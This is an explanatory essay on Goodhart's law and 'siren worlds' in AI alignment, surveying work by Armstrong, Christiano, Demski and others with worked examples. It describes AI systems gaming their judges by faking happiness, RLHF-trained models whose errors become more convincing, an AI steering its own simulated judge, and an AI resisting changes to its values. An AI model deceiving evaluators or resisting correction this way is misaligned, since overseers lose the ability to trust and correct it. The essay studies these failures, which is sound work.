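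Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in thousands of small simulated environments, including grids, decision trees and randomly generated worlds. For each one, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed it with the other in varying proportions to make ten imperfect substitutes. They then optimised each substitute more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward was lower under the strongest optimisation than under some weaker level.

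They explain the drop geometrically. The possible ways of behaving form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function points in some direction through it. If the true and substitute rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, increasing the substitute reward at first raises the true reward too. When the path hits a face, it must turn along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each new face brings another chance of this, so a drop becomes more likely as optimisation continues. Drops are less likely when the two rewards point in similar directions.

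The commenter was right that a valley isn't inevitable, since about four in five of these experiments had no drop. Even when there was a drop, the final result wasn't necessarily worse than the starting point. But the substitutes were random mixtures in tiny environments, so we can't infer from them how often human judgement would fail in a search through whole futures, where some options look good only because of flaws in that judgement.

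The obvious remedy is to stop early, and Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop. Neth suggests, less formally, stopping as soon as things get worse and then looking for a better measure, though he concedes that it may be hard to tell when that happens. It is even harder in Armstrong's case, since a marketing world would look better at every step.

### Optimising with the doubt built in

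Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, looks for ways to keep optimising safely. He proposes giving an AI our best guess at what we value, together with an account of how wrong that guess may be. He lists siren worlds among the ideas that had made him more uncertain about human values.

His example is a robot crossing a room full of objects. It loses 1 point for every turn it takes and 100 for running over a baby. With only these rules, it avoids the baby and smashes the vases. If we add that about one in six unfamiliar objects matters to us, and that breaking one of those loses 10 points, the robot takes a longer route that crosses only two objects, for an expected total of about −12.3. It can also learn that we are overconfident. If we had raised our estimate from one in twelve to one in nine and then to one in six, and each estimate had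 proved too low, the robot could infer that the real figure was nearer one in three and take more care than we had asked for.

The same idea helps with the 100 units. Suppose the true value is √a + √b, but the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that b matters. It will maximise √a + 0.5√b by putting 80 units into a and 20 into b. The true value is then 13.4, compared with 10 if it had ignored b. Even giving b a 10% chance of mattering raises the true value from 10 to 10.9. If value were a + b, however, the AI would still put everything into a, because a unit that certainly matters is worth more than one that might not.

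Armstrong drew the same lesson that December in *When Goodharting is optimal*. A robot that doesn't know which of two squares earns the reward should go to the likelier one and stay there, even if it is only slightly likelier. If the returns on each square diminish mildly, the robot should alternate between them. He thinks we fear Goodhart's law partly because we know that our values have diminishing returns and suspect that the AI's goal doesn't. For example, doubling the amount of friendship in the universe would not make up for losing all the fun.

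He concludes that we needn't fear Goodhart's law too much if the AI weighs all the candidate goals by their probability, puts them on a common scale, builds in diminishing returns, and includes the right goal among its candidates without unfairly penalizing it. *When Goodharting is optimal* calls the last condition the hardest to ensure. An AI that has never considered b gives it no probability, so the outcome it chooses again has a true value of 10.

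Abram Demski, another researcher on the forum, was not convinced. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he asks why a mixture of imperfect goals should be safe to maximise when each is dangerous alone, since the mixture is itself an imperfect goal. Even if the true goal has some probability, the plan with the highest score may not serve it at all. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 0.4 and the other candidates together have 0.6. A plan that scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on all the others gets 0.6 overall, which beats a plan that scores 0.55 on every goal. Demski says that, without further assumptions, the true goal is guaranteed some consideration only if its weight is above one half.

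The first reply, apparently from Armstrong, accepts this for goals that are roughly proportional to resources but not for fragile ones. If the true goal counts the loss of something essential as −10 instead of 0, the first plan's total drops to −3.4 and it loses easily. Demski also mentions multiplying the scores, with the weights as exponents, so that a zero on any candidate makes the whole plan worth zero, but he thinks this probably has problems of its own.

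A commenter on Demski's post argued that siren worlds would score badly under such a mixture, because some plausible candidate would give hidden suffering an enormous negative value. The AI could also ask us about any plan that its candidates scored differently. Demski answered that at some point further questions are no longer worth asking. The AI then puts all its effort into maximising the remaining mixture, and he asked whether this would lead to siren worlds again. The candidates give similar scores to familiar plans, on which people have given feedback, and differ most on strange ones, so the highest totals may well belong to strange plans. Doubt about hidden suffering also helps only if the AI can detect the suffering, or at least gives it a fair probability.

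A later project, *AISC team report*, came to a similar view. An agent with ideal beliefs about how its score relates to true value would choose as well as its knowledge allowed. But designers usually have little data about the best plans, so the agent has to rely on its initial assumptions, which are hard to get right.

In the discussion of Armstrong's April post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that an AI that stays uncertain about what we value would waste astronomical resources on things we might value but don't. Armstrong accepted that known loss to avoid the more likely failure of maximising the wrong thing, especially since he thinks human values have diminishing returns. In the example with 100 units, if b turns out to be worthless, the AI that spent 20 units on it gets 8.9 instead of 10.

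## Changing the judge: stronger inspection, honest explanation, or an AI that does not aim at approval

Even with a limited search or a better target, an AI still looks for whatever a judge will score highly, and the judge still has to notice when something is wrong. Other proposals change this arrangement by making the judge much better, giving the judge an honest adviser, or building an AI that isn't trying to win approval.

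### Making fakery cost more than the real thing

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources and uses them to maximize its score from a judge. Each unit spent on making people happy adds 1 point, while each unit spent on faking happiness adds 3 points and helps nobody. The AI will spend all 100 units on faking happiness and score 300. If closer inspection cuts the reward for faking to 0.9 points per unit, the AI will instead spend everything on making people happy and score 100.

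Inspection can work even if the judge doesn't fully see through every fake, as long as every fake takes more effort than the real thing. But a maximiser will use whichever trick gains the most approval for the effort, so a single easy one is enough to defeat inspection. If there are 1,000 possible tricks and inspection has an independent 99% chance of making each one harder than the real thing, the chance that at least one is still easier is more than 99.99%.

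A commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* proposed that the AI submit its designs in an open format, so that people or other AIs could check whether the inhabitants were free or only puppets. That might defeat one trick if the inspectors knew what to look for, but the search would then find worlds that pass this check too.

Another commenter suggested measuring the problem by giving the Oracle only half of the things we care about and counting how often its worlds happen to satisfy the other half. A low rate would be a clear warning, but a high rate would be less informative, because the things we can write down and withhold may be unlike those we have never managed to put into words.

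Even ordinary training can make an AI's mistakes harder for human judges to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human feedback, then had people check their answers under time pressure. The training didn't make the models better at answering questions about long texts or at writing programs, but it made their mistakes more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The researchers could count these errors because they knew the right answers. We have no such answers for whole futures, so we couldn't use a similar experiment to measure how often people would approve a terrible one.

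### A judge with unlimited time to think

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a judge without the usual human limits. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines what is good, instead of a list of good things. Christiano's procedure works roughly like this:

1. Record a person's behaviour in great detail, and define a model of that person as the simplest program that would produce the same record.
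2. Imagine putting the model in a comfortable simulated environment, with enormous computing power and as much time to think as it wants.
3. Let whatever it finally concludes define the AI's goal.

The AI never has to run this simulation. It acts on its best guess about the conclusion, just as a mathematician can have a good idea of a calculation's result without finishing it. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

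Christiano replied in the comments on Armstrong's post that he didn't see why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation if both are parts of a hypothetical process that defines "good". He also pointed out that his proposal never searched for good worlds. Its only brute-force searches were for formal descriptions of physics and human brains, as an idealised way of learning from data.

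Armstrong answered that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, whereas an excellent evaluation is "essentially a value alignment problem solved". Christiano replied that neither the search nor the evaluation requires an AI when the process is hypothetical.

I think each was right about a different situation. A definition can stipulate a million years of careful thought as easily as a powerful search, because nobody has to carry out either. But if real people have a week to accept or reject a real AI's design, a definition doesn't give them more time.

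The hypothetical judge could still go wrong. With so much computing power, the simulated person might search through possible worlds and pick the best-looking one, which brings back Armstrong's original problem. Long isolation might warp their values, and social pressure might lead a whole simulated community astray. A defender can say that the people inside the simulation will know about any danger we can think of now, and can take precautions such as watching one part of the simulation from another. This works only if they act before their values have changed so much that they no longer want to.

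The AI might also influence its own judge. If the simulated people try to work out how the AI would act on each conclusion they might reach, the AI has a reason to behave in whatever way would lead them to choose an easy goal. They could avoid this by refusing to consider the AI at all, but then they would be choosing its goal without checking what the AI would do with that goal.

Christiano asks less of the judge in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, where he defines the value of an action, instead of a whole world, as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. This reflection only has to be as wise as the AI. If the AI can't predict that we would like some benefit of an action, a wiser judge's approval of that benefit couldn't affect the AI's choice. Actions are also easier to judge than worlds, because we might have to think about a possible world for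 so long that we became very different people.

This deals well with failures of foresight, but I'm less sure about deception. Even a judge as wise as the AI has to resist every trick, while the AI needs to find only one that works. Judging actions helps most when there are few to choose from. If an AI can only press one of ten buttons, we have ten actions to worry about. If it can write a 1,500-character message using only the 26 letters and spaces, there are about 10^2147 possible messages, and some may be extremely good at persuading people to do something terrible.

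One commenter in the 2014 thread proposed a more modest judge: a simulated philosophy student, perhaps in the first year of a degree, who knows what liberty means. The AI would be told to avoid anything this student would regard as a violation of liberty. Armstrong objected that most of the problem lies in defining what it means to "tell" the AI this, or for the simulated brain to "think" that something is an offence against liberty. He noted that the idea was close to Christiano's. He thought that making the AI obey the student was probably doable, but that it would be very hard to define which ways of questioning the student are acceptable. This matters because an AI that can choose the questions has a lot of influence over the answers.

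### Could an honest AI always explain what is wrong?

Another commenter wondered why anyone with a trustworthy Oracle would ask it to design future worlds, when it would be simpler to have it study human culture and explain what goodness is. If we couldn't trust its explanation, the commenter argued, we shouldn't trust it to explore futures for us either. Armstrong agreed that this was another argument against relying on an AI that is constrained but not friendly.

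In January 2019 Armstrong considered what an honest AI could tell us. *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* defines a hellworld as a world that is very bad by our own standards, such as one where large numbers of simulated people are being tortured, even though it might look wonderful on the surface. He first argues that its badness could be impossible to describe to us. Only a finite number of things can be described to a human, and far fewer without fundamentally changing that person's values. A powerful AI trying to build a hellworld could therefore make the hellish parts too complicated to describe.

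He then supposes that a second AI is advising us, and that everything it says increases our understanding. He thinks this adviser can always summarise what is wrong with the hellworld, even if it can't describe that world in full. Our values are incomplete and changeable, so calling a world bad makes sense only if there is some procedure for establishing what we value. The procedure might pick out the values that stay constant, reconcile the ones that conflict, or work out what we would value after more thought. The adviser can tell us which value the world violates and which part of the procedure produced that value. If there is no single accepted procedure, it can list the plausible ones and say under which of them this world is a hellworld.

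If no such summary were possible, even in the most general terms, Armstrong doesn't see how the world could be violating our values, because those values come from us and don't exist independently of us.

Commenters tried to find a counterexample. One imagined a world that looks like ours but contains a kind of suffering infinitely worse than any we know, felt only by animals and by people who can't speak, so nobody would report it. We might already be living in such a world. Armstrong replied that the commenter had just described it to us. The same commenter suggested that some worlds might be like bad works of art, which people can recognise as bad without being able to explain why in formal language. Armstrong said this was the sort of case he feared. Even here, an honest adviser could show us the bad part and let us react.

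If a world still seems awful after long thought, honest explanation and examination with the best tools, something has probably gone wrong. Some people hope for a future so good that no human could ever understand why, and worry that our limited judgement will make us reject it, but that is a less likely explanation. A eutopia may well be frightening at first, as *Eutopia is Scary* argued, but it shouldn't stay frightening once someone has explained it properly.

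Siren worlds are still possible, because a siren world only has to pass the inspection we actually carry out, while Armstrong's conclusion is about what an honest adviser could tell us. He says that a trustworthy AI acting as devil's advocate would let us avoid hellworlds, but he is "very sceptical" about getting one. He thinks that if we could, we would probably have already solved the problem of building a friendly AI.

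We need to trust an adviser less if we ask it for evidence instead of a verdict. A commenter compared a good summary to a mathematical proof, which picks out the facts that let us see for ourselves that a result is true. This works better for claims that something bad is happening than for claims that nothing bad is. If the adviser says that people are being tortured in a particular place, we can go and look, but to be sure that nobody is being tortured anywhere, we would have to search the whole world. A dishonest adviser can also keep quiet about what it knows.

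Even accurate explanations can change the values they are supposed to inform. When someone questioned whether this was a serious limit, the reply was to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without any change in your values. The lecture might change only our views about how to get what we ultimately want, but in many areas we have no settled values until someone asks us a question, and the wording can decide which ones we form. The thread's example was whether Soviet and American journalists should be free to visit each other's countries. In a well-known survey, Americans were more willing to let Soviet reporters in if the interviewer had first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones. An AI could use this effect without lying, so Armstrong has to assume that his adviser is not only truthful but also chooses what to say, and in what order, for our benefit.

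### Wanting a good world, or wanting a good score

In the 2014 thread, a commenter compared marketing worlds to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it fails on new data. Armstrong said the comparison was close but not exact. In his view, the AI has learned the wrong target and tries to make us approve of its choice instead of trying to make a good one.

This suggests a more radical remedy. Suppose a mother could choose whether her son will care about working hard at school or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first she may see no difference. But if he cares about her judgment, he gains as much from fooling her as from working, and fooling her will get easier as he gets cleverer. If he cares about working hard, he gains nothing by fooling her. He may even walk away when his friends talk about video games before a maths lesson, because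 he expects that if he stayed he would daydream about the games in class.

An AI built to propose the plans that a grader will score most highly is seeking approval, like the boy who wants his mother's good opinion. A better grader doesn't change that, and neither does an imaginary one that the AI can't tamper with. If the AI's goal is to find the plan that Aristotle would have rated most highly after a year's thought, it will look for whatever would most impress him, including plans that would impress him only because he misunderstood them. The same objection applies to indirect normativity if the AI searches for whatever the simulated thinkers would score highest. It wouldn't apply to an AI that worked out which program those thinkers would recommend, ran that program and shut itself down, because that AI wouldn't be trying to maximise a score.

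On this view, the danger comes from a particular design and isn't an unavoidable part of giving an AI good goals. In that design, one part of the system searches for the other part's mistakes, and the other part must not make any. This can be safe in simple cases. If the grader gives 1 to a single plan we have written out in full and 0 to everything else, the AI will carry out that plan. But we want a powerful AI because it can find plans we couldn't have written ourselves, and those are the plans the grader is most likely to misjudge.

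Making plans doesn't require this sort of search. People usually think of a few options, judge how good each one seems, and choose. They don't look for the option that would give them the strongest possible feeling of approval. They can still be fooled. The hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to cure his distraction with amateur brain surgery. But that would be a mistake by his own standards, and as he became wiser he would try to avoid such mistakes.

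The main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the values we want. The mother might end up with a boy who loves difficult work, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse marks as he does. Considering only two or three plans doesn't help much either, unless we know that whatever produced them was aiming at the right thing.

In the 2014 thread, a commenter explained why training makes this hard. Whenever we show an AI an example of something good, the example also has all the physical signs that we labelled it good. An AI that learns to value those signs will fit the examples as well as one that learns to value goodness. So designers who try to build an AI that cares about people may get one that cares about approval instead.

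How much this matters depends on what goes wrong. For example, an AI might divide 100 units among happiness, freedom and fakery. The judge gives 1 point for each unit of happiness or freedom and 3 for each unit of fakery. The true value is the square root of happiness plus the square root of freedom.

| What the AI maximises | Happiness | Freedom | Fakery | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
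| The judge's score | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Happiness only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Both, with freedom at half its proper weight | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 13.4 |
| Both, correctly weighted | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 14.1 |

In this example, an AI with badly mistaken values does far better than one that aims at approval, and giving a value the wrong weight loses very little value overall. But if true value is the smaller of happiness and freedom, an AI that aims only at happiness produces a world worth 0, the same as an AI that aims at a high score. An AI with values of its own has no reason to build a marketing world, but it may still build a world that lacks something essential.

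The search for better plans can also push an AI to reinterpret its values. Suppose an AI wants to make diamonds and finds a cheaper process that leaves a few impurities. It has to decide whether the results still count as diamonds, and if it runs thousands of factories, it has a lot to gain from deciding that they do. One reply is that an AI that really cares about diamonds will be careful here, because it doesn't want to fill the world with something else. But that care protects the AI's idea of a diamond, which may differ from ours.

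One advantage of an AI that aims at our approval is that we don't have to decide in advance what we value. If we don't know whether we want diamonds or sapphires, we can give the highest score to plans that help us find out, and change the scores later. An AI with its own values has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. If we left freedom out of those values by mistake, the AI would have no reason to let us add it.
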